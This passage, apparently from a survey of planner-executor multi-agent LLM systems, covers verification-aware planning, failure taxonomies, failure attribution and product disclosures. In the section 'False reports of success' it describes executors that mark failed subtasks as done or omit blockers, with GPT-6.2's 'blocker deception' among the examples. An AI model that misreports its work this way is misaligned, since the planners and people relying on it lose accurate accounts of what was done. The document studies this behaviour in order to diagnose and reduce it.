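Leni's verifier judges a result against the user's request. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriMAP, a system whose planner states in advance what each result must satisfy. The planner writes a dependency graph of subtasks and attaches several checks to each one. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a verifier model. In the hotel example, the planner could attach a check that the total at checkout is no more than $400.

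VeriMAP's executors receive only their own subtask and the earlier results it needs, not the original request. If a result fails any check, the executor gets an explanation of the failure and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan and the system starts over. The table compares VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with two simpler teams. Every team used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the executor.

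| Test | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Team without checks | Team with a general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programming problems | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Hard programming problems | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

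The team without checks did worse than the single agent on all five tests. Its result was especially poor on grade-school mathematics, where GPT-4o mini scored 90.0% working alone. Dividing these easy problems into subtasks and passing the pieces along lowered that score by 33 points, even though a stronger model did the planning. Adding checks recovered the loss, and VeriMAP scored slightly higher than the single GPT-4.1 agent.

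VeriMAP's advantage over the single agent ranged from 0.4 to 9.8 points, and it usually cost more to run. The results also depended on the planner. With the reasoning model o3 as planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent by 10 points on Olympiad problems but lost by 6 on short programming problems. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored 64.6% on the news questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The executor was still GPT-4o mini, so VeriMAP didn't make full use of Claude's skill at searching.

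One Olympiad problem shows how a specific check can help. The task was to find a value of x for which no value of a satisfies the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the executor gave both as answers. The general verifier accepted this, but VeriMAP's planner had written a program that substituted each candidate into the original equation. At x = −2 the equation holds for every a, so the program rejected that value, and the executor corrected its answer to 2.

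Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP's checks still wrongly accepted a result in 55.4% of cases on Olympiad problems. The totals suggest that this is a share of all problems. If so, the checks passed almost all of the wrong final answers, which made up 58.8% of the total. The checks can also be too strict. On hard programming problems, they wrongly rejected 21.6% of results. The general verifier rejected no correct results there, but it accepted far more wrong ones (72%, compared with 23% for VeriMAP). Because the planner writes both the plan and the checks, a misunderstanding of the request is likely to appear in both.

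### Success after failed steps

A system can reach the right result after making invalid tool calls. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Oracle, measured how often this happens. A tool call counts as executable if the tool exists, its inputs have the right form, any earlier results it needs are available, and the current state of the system allows the action.

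Suppose an agent tries to delete a contact by phone number, but the call is rejected because the tool requires a contact ID. The agent then looks up the ID and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the run's first-error depth, the step at which the first invalid call occurs, is 1. For a run of T steps with first-error depth F, the share completed before any error is (F − 1)/T, which is zero here. A run with no invalid calls has F = T + 1 and scores 1.

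Let E be the share of runs with no invalid calls, s the success rate of those runs, and R the success rate of the rest, which the researchers call the recovery rate. The overall success rate is then

E·s + (1 − E)·R

In one set of 200 runs with Llama 4 Maverick, only 10 had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. The other 190 runs each had at least one invalid call, and 138 of them (73%) succeeded. The overall success rate was 74%, but 93% of the successful runs included an invalid call.

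Rezaeian and colleagues compared four ways of using a plan. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on a function-calling test called BFCL and on ToolSandbox.

| Method | BFCL: no invalid calls | BFCL: task success | ToolSandbox: no invalid calls | ToolSandbox: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 69% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78% | 78% | 82% | 61% |
| Executor follows an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 48% | 69% |
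| Executor follows a checked plan | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% |

Agents that followed an unchecked plan had the highest or joint-highest success rate on both BFCL and ToolSandbox, but more than half of their runs contained an invalid call. When a verifier checked the plan before execution, most of these calls disappeared. Success did not fall on BFCL, and the 6-point drop on ToolSandbox could be due to chance. Plans seem to help on BFCL, although the agents with plans also used extra computation to write them.

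Checking showed no clear benefit on a third test, τ³-bench, in which agents handle airline and retail customers. Adding a GPT-5.4 verifier raised the share of runs without invalid calls by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.0. The verifier also added about 40,700 tokens and almost three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies make advance plans outdated, which would be a problem for any system that checks a plan only once, at the start.

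The harm an invalid call does depends on how the system handles it. The rejected deletion changed nothing and took only a little time, but an invalid call could do more harm in an office system that charges for each request or alerts a colleague after an error. A run without invalid calls can still be completely wrong. The executor that paid $414 for the hotel room made only valid calls, so it would have received a perfect score on this measure.

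### Training the orchestrator

Most orchestrators are general-purpose models given instructions on how to plan. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to orchestrate. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes those that lead to good results more likely. The executors did not change during training.

E³-Orch's orchestrator first sets a milestone, such as finding the sources needed to answer a question. It writes a dependency graph for that milestone alone, assigns each subtask to an executor and runs independent subtasks in parallel. After reading the results, it sets another milestone or gives its final answer. This approach falls between writing a complete plan at the start and choosing one step at a time.

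During training, it is hard to tell which decision made a long task succeed or fail. Liu and colleagues start with several complete attempts at a task, then return to a particular milestone or plan, have the model make that decision again, and rerun everything after it. Because the earlier history stays the same, they can compare the outcomes of alternative decisions.

A decision that led to success once in one attempt has weaker support than one that succeeded four times in four. The reward for performance takes this into account. If k of n attempts succeeded, it equals

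1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, and four in four earn 0.996, although both have a success rate of 100%. Decisions also earn rewards for low cost and for valid plans.

E³-Orch, a trained orchestrator, beat the best competing system by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven tests. With GPT-5 mini as the executor, it scored 45.7% on GAIA. Another trained orchestrator, MAS-Orchestra, scored 43.1%, the best untrained orchestrator scored 33.5% and a single ReAct agent scored 29.1%. MasRouter, which was also trained, scored 31.2%, lower than the best untrained orchestrator.

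All the orchestrators in this comparison used the same small model or a trained version of it. The results show that training can improve a weak orchestrator, but not that a trained small model would beat a leading model with good instructions. Alibaba's phone assistant, described earlier, is a stronger example of a trained planner, but coordinating other agents was its weakest category.

The training also taught E³-Orch to send more work to the cheaper of two executors on mathematics and GAIA, and more to the stronger one in a simulated household. Without the reward for low cost, the executors used 24% to 82% more tokens, while performance fell by only 1 to 2 points. Liu and colleagues report 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token as the best competitor. That figure counts only the text the executors write, not the orchestrator's tokens or anything the models read. It also excludes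 training, which required repeated runs of about 7,000 tasks.

Changing the executors made a bigger difference on GAIA than changing the orchestrator. With Qwen2.5-7B executors, E³-Orch scored 20.5%, below a single GPT-5 mini agent. When Liu and colleagues replaced those executors with GPT-5 mini, without retraining the orchestrator, the score rose to 45.7%. In tests by Dong and colleagues, by contrast, a weak planner did more harm than a weak executor. Their executors only had to call the right function, while GAIA's had to search, read and calculate, so a good plan could not make up for poor execution.

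## What records of failed runs show

To find out how a run went wrong, someone has to read its trace. Studies of failed runs either sort the mistakes into types or look for the mistake that made the run fail. Most of these studies cover teams of agents in general, only some of which have an orchestrator. The most direct evidence on planners and executors comes from 58 failed runs of Magentic-One.

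### Fourteen failure modes

Many later studies use MAST, a list of failure modes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). To make the list, the team collected traces from seven open-source systems working on more than 200 tasks. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and named the problems as they found them instead of starting from a fixed list.

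Three experts then labeled the same 15 traces separately, in rounds, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The correction is large for rare problems. If two people each mark a problem in 10% of traces at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so even 98% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.89. A score of 0.88 is high, but these labelers had worked out the definitions together, and strangers using the list might agree less. A language model given the definitions reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. That made it practical to label many more traces, and *MASIF* (2026) puts the total at 1,642.

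| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent takes over another's job | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Losing history | An agent forgets recent events | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | The team misses the condition that ends the job | 12.4% |
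| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | The team loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | An agent guesses at something unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | The work moves away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on something another needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent | An agent disregards what it was told | 1.9% |
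| | Acting against its own reasoning | An agent concludes one thing and does another | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | The team finishes before the goal is met | 6.2% |
| | Missing or partial check | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Wrong check | A checker approves a faulty result | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, not of runs, and one run can contain several failures. Other charts in the same paper give different percentages, so small differences between failure modes mean little. An earlier version of the paper called the first group "specification issues". The newer name fits better because an agent may repeat a finished step even when its specification is clear.

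Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop make up 28% of the failures. In a planner-executor system, both are largely the orchestrator's responsibility, and repetition was also the most common error in Magentic-One's own error analysis. But two of the seven systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company whose staff work in a mostly fixed order, with no planner choosing subtasks for each request. A developer therefore can't use the overall shares to work out how often an orchestrator fails.

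Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which originally succeeded on 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer instructions about each agent's role raised this to 34.4%, and a redesign that sent work back until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied raised it to 40.6%. These rates fit 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so chance could explain much of the gain. The redesign also gave the agents more rounds of work. On HumanEval, an easier programming test, it added only about two points. Identifying the failures didn't make them easy to fix, since ChatDev still failed most of the harder tasks after both repairs.

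### Later uses of the list

The systems behind these percentages are now outdated, but researchers still apply the list to newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to investigation agents running on three models and, unusually, compared failed runs with successful ones. Wrong checks best distinguished the two groups, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

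Part of that gap may come from the labeling. When an agent approves its own wrong answer, a labeler has good reason to mark the check as wrong, however the agent carried it out. The successful runs are more informative. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a wrong check, so a study of failures alone would have made wrong checks look more decisive than they were.

The list also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted problems that developers had reported on GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the reported cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The difference in sources probably explains much of this, because people post on GitHub about building and maintaining software, while Cemri and colleagues read what agents wrote to each other. The 63% is also a rough figure. When the researchers inspected 50 cases individually, they judged 78% impossible to express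 in MAST, but these judgments agreed with the type-by-type comparison in only 36 cases (a kappa of about 0.32). MAST did make finer distinctions than the GitHub-based list about coordination between agents.

A team's design affects which failures it can have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep their own information private. It argues that losing history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps (the most common failure in the original study) require a shared process, so they don't arise in such teams. To account for such differences, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a new list of failure types from each system's own traces. It produced 13 role-specific failure types for one team with distinct roles and none for a simple pair of solver and verifier. A custom list should suit a developer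 debugging one product, but it makes products harder to compare.

### One failed run, step by step

Cemri and colleagues published part of a trace from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In it, a Supervisor (the orchestrator) directs a Phone Agent (an executor) on a job that requires contact information from the user's phone account.

| Step | What the Supervisor knows | What the Phone Agent knows |
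|---|---|---|
| The Supervisor asks for the contacts and gives an email address as the username | It has the email address and wrongly assumes that the app accepts it | It has the instruction |
| The Phone Agent reads the app's documentation | Nothing new | The username must be a phone number |
| The Phone Agent logs in with the email address anyway | Nothing new | The instruction conflicts with the documentation |
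| The login fails | The login failed, but not why | The login failed, and the documentation explains why |
| The two exchange more messages and try again | Still not the reason | Still the reason |
| The Supervisor marks the task as failed | The job didn't get done | The same, plus the unreported rule |

The Supervisor made the first mistake, a small one. By the second step, the Phone Agent had the information needed to correct it but couldn't change the instruction. It could have reported the rule or asked for a phone number, and the Supervisor could have asked why the login had failed. Cemri and colleagues label the Phone Agent's silence as withholding information, although the Supervisor's failure to ask would also fit their list of failure types.

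A reader can spot this failure only because the Phone Agent opened the documentation, which put the rule in the trace. If an executor sees something important in a screenshot and never writes it down, the trace may not show that it withheld anything. The 0.8% share for this failure mode may therefore be too low.

This run ended in an admitted failure instead of a wrong answer, which at least left the user knowing that the job wasn't done.

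### False reports of success

An executor can also report that a subtask is done when it isn't, or return a partial result without mentioning what got in the way. Suppose an executor has to total twelve monthly invoices and one file is missing. If it returns the sum of the other eleven, the planner receives a total in the expected form and passes it to the agent that writes the budget, which has no reason to look for a twelfth invoice. Every later step then runs normally, and the planner doesn't make the new plan that a report of the missing file would have triggered.

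The reliability of an executor's "done" reports depends on how often it reports its failures as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose an executor completes 90% of its subtasks, reports half of its failures, and marks the other half "done". Its "done" reports are then true 0.90/0.95 of the time, or about 95%. If a planner receives ten such reports and the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that all ten are true. At the same 90% completion rate, that chance would be 35% if the executor reported none of its failures and 100% if it reported all of them.

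OpenAI tested its models for this kind of omission in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception" and covers it in a separate section.

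These tests examined models rather than planner-executor teams, so they don't measure how often a planner would accept such a report or what it would do next. Still, a model that omits obstacles when reporting to people may well do the same when reporting to a planner. The effect of the added instructions suggests that a simple precaution is to require every handoff to list what the executor could not do.

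Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of the same models complained of tasks ending too soon and of unproductive loops. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. The complaints are anecdotal and don't show how often these failures occur.

An agent can accurately report what it checked and still be wrong about the result if it checked too little. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, but it produced one that took pairs of board coordinates. Its reviewing agents tended to make shallow checks, such as whether the code would run, and a program can pass those while breaking the rules of chess or failing to do what the user asked.

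Later agents in a sequence can also turn thin evidence into a confident answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents forecasting the outcome of a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this failure happens.

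*MAESTRO* (2026) notes that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so a developer who searches the logs for errors will miss them. In the same study, three further models classified failures based on the team's final response and the correct answer, but they disagreed on the details.

### Which agent, and which step

Failure attribution tries to identify which agent made the decisive mistake in a failed run, and at which step, so that a developer knows what to repair. Sorting failures into types doesn't provide that information. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can attribute failures. It contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web tasks. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for each question.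 The other 58 are the Magentic-One runs, which last up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs and named one agent, one step and a reason for each log. They then settled uncertain cases together and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, for example, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

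Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the mistake: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time and stopping at the first error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table averages the results over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
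|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once | 54% | 9% |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14% |
| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |

The paper's main figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than guessing at finding the step. A combined method, which first chose an agent from the whole log and then searched only that agent's steps, found the right step in 12% of the Magentic-One runs. This was better than any method alone on those runs but used about 149,000 tokens. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three basic methods found almost none of the right steps.

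All three did better on totals than on single runs, and correctly identified WebSurfer, the browsing specialist, as the agent responsible for the most Magentic-One failures. This may not conflict with the experiments in which weak planners did more damage than weak executors, because a browsing agent on web tasks has many chances to go wrong and the totals don't adjust for how often each agent acted. The totals also count each failure against only one agent, so if WebSurfer misreads a page and the orchestrator accepts the result, the failure may count only against WebSurfer.

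Later methods have improved on these results. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) reported 57.6% accuracy for the agent and 29.4% for the step across all 184 runs. *DeFA* (October 2026) reported new scores for the step-at-a-time method using three models, which named the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the right step in 22% to 27%. Counted the same way, over all 184 runs, GPT-4o's original step scores were 13% when it was not given the correct answer and 20% when it was, so the improvement is smaller than the headline figure of 14.2% suggests.

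Allowing an error of three steps either way raised the 2026 scores to about 60%. But two thirds of the runs have ten steps or fewer, so that seven-step window covers most of the log. A developer with a 100-step Magentic-One trace can use a model's answer as a suggestion about where to start reading.

### From labels to causes

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, they choose the earliest. Their formula assumes that every action after the correction is also correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless one, because correcting it would leave a run with no mistakes, which would succeed.

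The experts followed a more practical guideline, choosing the agent with the most serious mistake and then picking a step. They had to name an agent even if none had obviously erred. Their labels are careful opinions about what would have happened if that step had been correct, because they did not correct it and rerun the system.

In the hotel booking, which error is blamed for the overpayment depends on the rule used. Correcting either the planner's missing price limit or the search executor's wrong price could have prevented it. The planner's mistake came first, so it is the cause under a rule that selects the earliest decisive error, but an expert looking for the most serious error might choose the executor's. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps in one run to count as causes, which suits a developer who could add a check at either point.

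Deliberately inserting an error makes it more certain which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor dataset built by inserting a mistake into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases that then failed. The responsible step is known because the run succeeded without the mistake.

Planted errors can leave traces that reveal their location, though. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the two systems in the dataset that record agents' reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately, without following the task, picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. One of the systems, ALFAgent, plays a text game. Its reasoning always stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had to judge the content, was right in 58.8% of ALFAgent runs. A model trained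 on such data could score almost perfectly by learning how the errors were inserted, and be of little use on a natural failure.

Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task avoids both problems, if there are enough successes. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* borrows this idea from software debugging. One standard formula, Tarantula, rates how suspicious an action is as

f/(f + s)

where f is the share of failed runs that contain the action and s the share of successful runs that do. An action found in 80% of failures and 20% of successes scores 0.8. If the team never succeeds, s has no value and the method breaks down, which is why Tarantula did worst of the formulas tested. It therefore can't help with the tasks on which a developer most needs it. A high score can also belong to a symptom. Repeated searches may be common in failed runs because an earlier instruction named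 the wrong person.

The most direct way to test whether a step caused a failure is to change that step and run the rest again. *MASIF* describes a system called DoVer that edits a trace this way and checks whether the outcome changes. One successful rerun is weak evidence, though, because agents often give different results on the same task. If a team of agents would succeed on 30% of reruns without any correction, then 30% of useless corrections will appear to work. A fair test would rerun each failure several times with the correction and several times without it.

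## What companies disclose and engineers report

Finding the step that made a run fail requires a trace, and people outside a company rarely get traces from its products. They rely instead on what the company publishes and what engineers tell researchers. Company documents and press reports show that several deployed products have a planner that directs executors. The broader surveys cover agents of all kinds, and the most detailed one suggests that engineers building an agent for a particular business process usually write the plan themselves instead of leaving it to a model.

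### Products that delegate

ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, uses a person's apps, files and browser to produce things like spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as working on a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps. The evidence for orchestration comes from OpenAI's technical documentation, since that description could also fit a single agent working through its own to-do list. According to the documentation, a main agent can start subagents, send them further instructions, wait for their results and combine these into one answer. The main agent keeps track of requirements and decisions, while the subagents return summaries instead of raw output. The main agent is therefore an orchestrator whenever it delegates, with the subagents as its executors.

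At most settings, ChatGPT Work delegates to subagents only if the user asks. At the Ultra setting, it can also start them unprompted when parallel work would make the job much faster or better. The same request can therefore go to one agent or several. A success rate for ChatGPT Work is weak evidence about orchestration unless the testers report the setting and whether any subagents ran.

Codex, the company's programming agent, uses the same mechanism. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it is on by default in current versions, but Codex starts subagents only when the user or a project's written instructions call for them. Unless someone chooses otherwise, a subagent runs on the same model as its parent, so the two probably share blind spots. OpenAI advises starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, because several agents editing code at once can create conflicts. Cognition and Anthropic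 give similar advice based on their own products.

The documentation covers how to start, configure and watch subagents, but not how the main agent checks what they report. It does describe one kind of failure, in which a subagent needs a new approval during a run where none can be requested, so the action fails and Codex passes the error back to the main agent.

Users sometimes work out such details by experiment. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) concluded in August that the cloud version can run subagents on three different models, that ordinary ChatGPT conversations can't, and that Ultra delegates more readily. OpenAI's documentation confirms the last point. Most companies don't confirm what users infer about their products, and an agent that shows a list of steps may or may not have a separate planner.

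OpenAI's design has also changed quickly. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, as one new model that combined web browsing with long research reports. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas, its separate browser. Test results for either product may not apply to ChatGPT Work.

Perplexity's Computer, launched in February 2026, divides work more visibly. According to Techzine, the user describes a desired result and the system splits it into tasks and subtasks for subagents, which work in parallel on research, documents or data. When the system runs into a problem, it creates more subagents to handle it. Fortune (2026) reported that Computer drew on 19 models and used Claude Opus 4.6 for orchestration and coding. These details come from press coverage of the launch, and the company may well have changed the models since. Creating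 subagents in response to a problem is a form of replanning, but a wrong result that looks valid wouldn't trigger it.

Delegation is common in programming tools. In March, Willison (2026) listed seven that had documentation for subagents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, where the feature was still experimental. This is good evidence about programming agents, but it doesn't show whether the same companies' browsing agents also delegate. Google, for example, could offer subagents in its command-line tool and still use a single model to click through web pages.

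### Platforms that leave the design to customers

Companies that sell agents to businesses often sell tools for building them, so the customer decides whether to include a planner. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, an October 2026 post about its Foundry platform, describes an example based on several customers' systems. An orchestrator checks whether a request is in scope and delegates it to specialist agents, which query company data, run code in an isolated environment or consult confidential documents. Microsoft generalized the example to protect its customers, so it shows a common pattern rather than the design of any one system. Customers can build the agents with Microsoft's own framework, LangGraph or their own code, and they are responsible for showing that the whole system behaves correctly.

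*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic outside account of commercial agents, documents 30 widely used products: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. The enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's agents, are typically workflow builders in which some steps contain an agent. On eight of the 13, including Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, customers arrange the steps on a visual canvas. One customer might fix every step, while another might give a single agent a broad goal and let it plan, so whether such a platform has a planner may depend on how the customer sets it up.

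The table separates what the evidence shows about each product from what it leaves open.

| Product | What the evidence shows | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | A main agent can start subagents and combine their results | Maker's documentation | How the main agent checks those results |
| Perplexity Computer | One model orchestrates, and subagents carry out the subtasks | Press reports | Which models fill the roles now |
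| Perplexity Comet | A browser agent completes a task without further input | Outside index | Whether it plans and browses with separate agents |
| Anthropic's research system | A lead agent directs subagents | Maker's account from 2025 | How much the design has changed since |
| Gemini CLI | Subagents existed as an experiment in March 2026 | Outside list of documentation | Whether Google's browsing agents use them |
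| Microsoft Foundry | Customers have built orchestrators with specialist agents | Maker's account | How many customers have done so |
| Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's agents | Customers build workflows with agents inside some steps | Outside index | Who plans a given job, the customer or a model |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Customers design agents on a visual canvas | Outside index | How much planning a model does at run time |

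Support for a communication standard is weaker evidence than any of this. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products supported MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Six, all enterprise platforms, supported A2A, the standard for messages between agents. A2A support lets a platform's customers connect an orchestrator to agents from other companies, but it doesn't show that many of them do.

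### What makers publish about testing

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each product in material that was public by the end of 2025. They found nothing for 17% of all entries and for 56% of those on safety and testing (135 of 240). Safety and testing information was missing most often for enterprise platforms (66% of entries), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

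Only four products had a system card, a maker's report on tests and risks, for the agent itself and not just for the model inside it. These were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although another passage in the same paper counts only two. Testing the agent itself matters for orchestration because tests of the model alone don't cover handoffs. A company could accurately report that its model rarely ignores an instruction, yet its product could still lose instructions whenever the planner summarizes them for an executor.

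Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and they found outside testing for only three. Nine products had published scores on capability tests. A buyer can therefore sometimes learn how often an agent completes a standard set of tasks, but seldom what it does when it fails.

Products also varied in how much information they provided for reconstructing a failed run. Ten showed detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed summaries. For many enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Without a record of the run, a customer whose agent files an incorrect expense request can't find out whether the planner or an executor made the mistake. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had none.

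A blank entry means that the researchers found no public information, but the maker may still have done testing. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. Fewer than a quarter responded at all, and only four sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't run the agents, so the Index measures disclosure, not performance. It stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include ChatGPT Work or Perplexity Computer.

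Part of the problem is that no single company controls the whole system. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, customers create agents by filling in templates, and the software selects an OpenAI model to run each one. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use their agents, and customers can't inspect the model. A full test of an agent would need cooperation from HubSpot, OpenAI and the customer.

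Most of the products also depend on the same few model suppliers. Nearly all those from companies that don't make their own models run mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A business that buys one agent to do a job and another company's agent to check it may therefore get the same model twice, or two models whose errors are closely correlated. Nine products let customers choose between suppliers, so customers who know about this risk can avoid it.

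### What engineers said in 2025

Agents that a company builds for its own staff or clients rarely appear in public documents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built such systems and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Eighty-six of the survey responses described systems in production or in a pilot with real users. Every question was optional, so many of the results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

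| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers defined the workflow in advance | 80% | 20 case studies |
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| System uses more than one model | 59% | 22 survey answers |
| People check results for correctness | 74% | 31 survey answers |
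| A language model judges results | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Team evaluates without a benchmark | 75% | 20 case studies |
| Technical performance is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |

In 16 of the 20 case studies, engineers set the sequence of tasks and the agent worked within it. For example, one system that helps clinics get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to carry out each step. The engineers do the planning that a model would do in a planner-executor system. Some of these systems had more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked its code.

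The survey's step counts don't establish that workflows were fixed, although Pan and colleagues treat them as further evidence of this. An agent could choose its own ten steps, and a fixed workflow could run for thirty before anyone looked at it. The answers may also mix different situations, such as an agent that answers a question after four steps and waits for the next one, and an agent that stops halfway through a job for approval. The paper is inconsistent about the 68%, giving it as both "at most" ten steps and "fewer than" ten.

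The figure for multiple models is not evidence of orchestration, because teams can use several models in ways that don't require one to direct another. Some teams sent simple subtasks to a small model and hard ones to a large model, as a planner might. Others combined a language model with one that produces speech. One team kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break prompts and tests written around the old model's behavior.

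The 68% comes from the 60 teams that answered the question about steps, and they weren't a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and events, and advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, in an online course and on social media. The case-study teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe. Even with a random sample of 60 teams, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. The researchers present the results as evidence of how practitioners think about deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

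The choice of cases limits the conclusions more than the sample size does. Pan and colleagues chose to study successful deployments and conclude that teams achieve reliability through careful system design. Without a comparable group of failed projects, the study can't show that fixed workflows made these deployments succeed, because most failed projects may have used fixed workflows too.

Most of the teams also did not measure reliability in a way that would allow a comparison. Fifteen of the 20 had no test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and side-by-side trials of two versions. Some had little choice, because a team automating insurance approvals, for example, may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or a payment fails. Teams that used a language model to judge results also used human reviewers. In one arrangement, an expert reviewed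 every low-confidence answer and a random sample of the others. The random sample is important because it lets experts find mistakes in answers that the judging model rated with high confidence.

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge, but the survey category behind this claim, which 11 of 29 respondents put first, also included speed, scale and computing resources. In interviews, teams reported more errors as tasks became more complex, especially when an agent had to combine different kinds of data. Other teams had trouble connecting agents to old company software, which limited what the agents could do.

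### What a fixed plan gives up

In interviews, engineers gave three reasons for limiting an agent's steps: the complexity of the problem, the time each step takes, and the fact that a model may plan the same job differently each time. The last reason is specific to plans made by models. A team can test each step of a fixed workflow separately with realistic inputs, but when a planner chooses the steps, a new request may produce a plan nobody has tested. An expert can also review a fixed workflow more easily, because the evidence for each decision is always in the same place.

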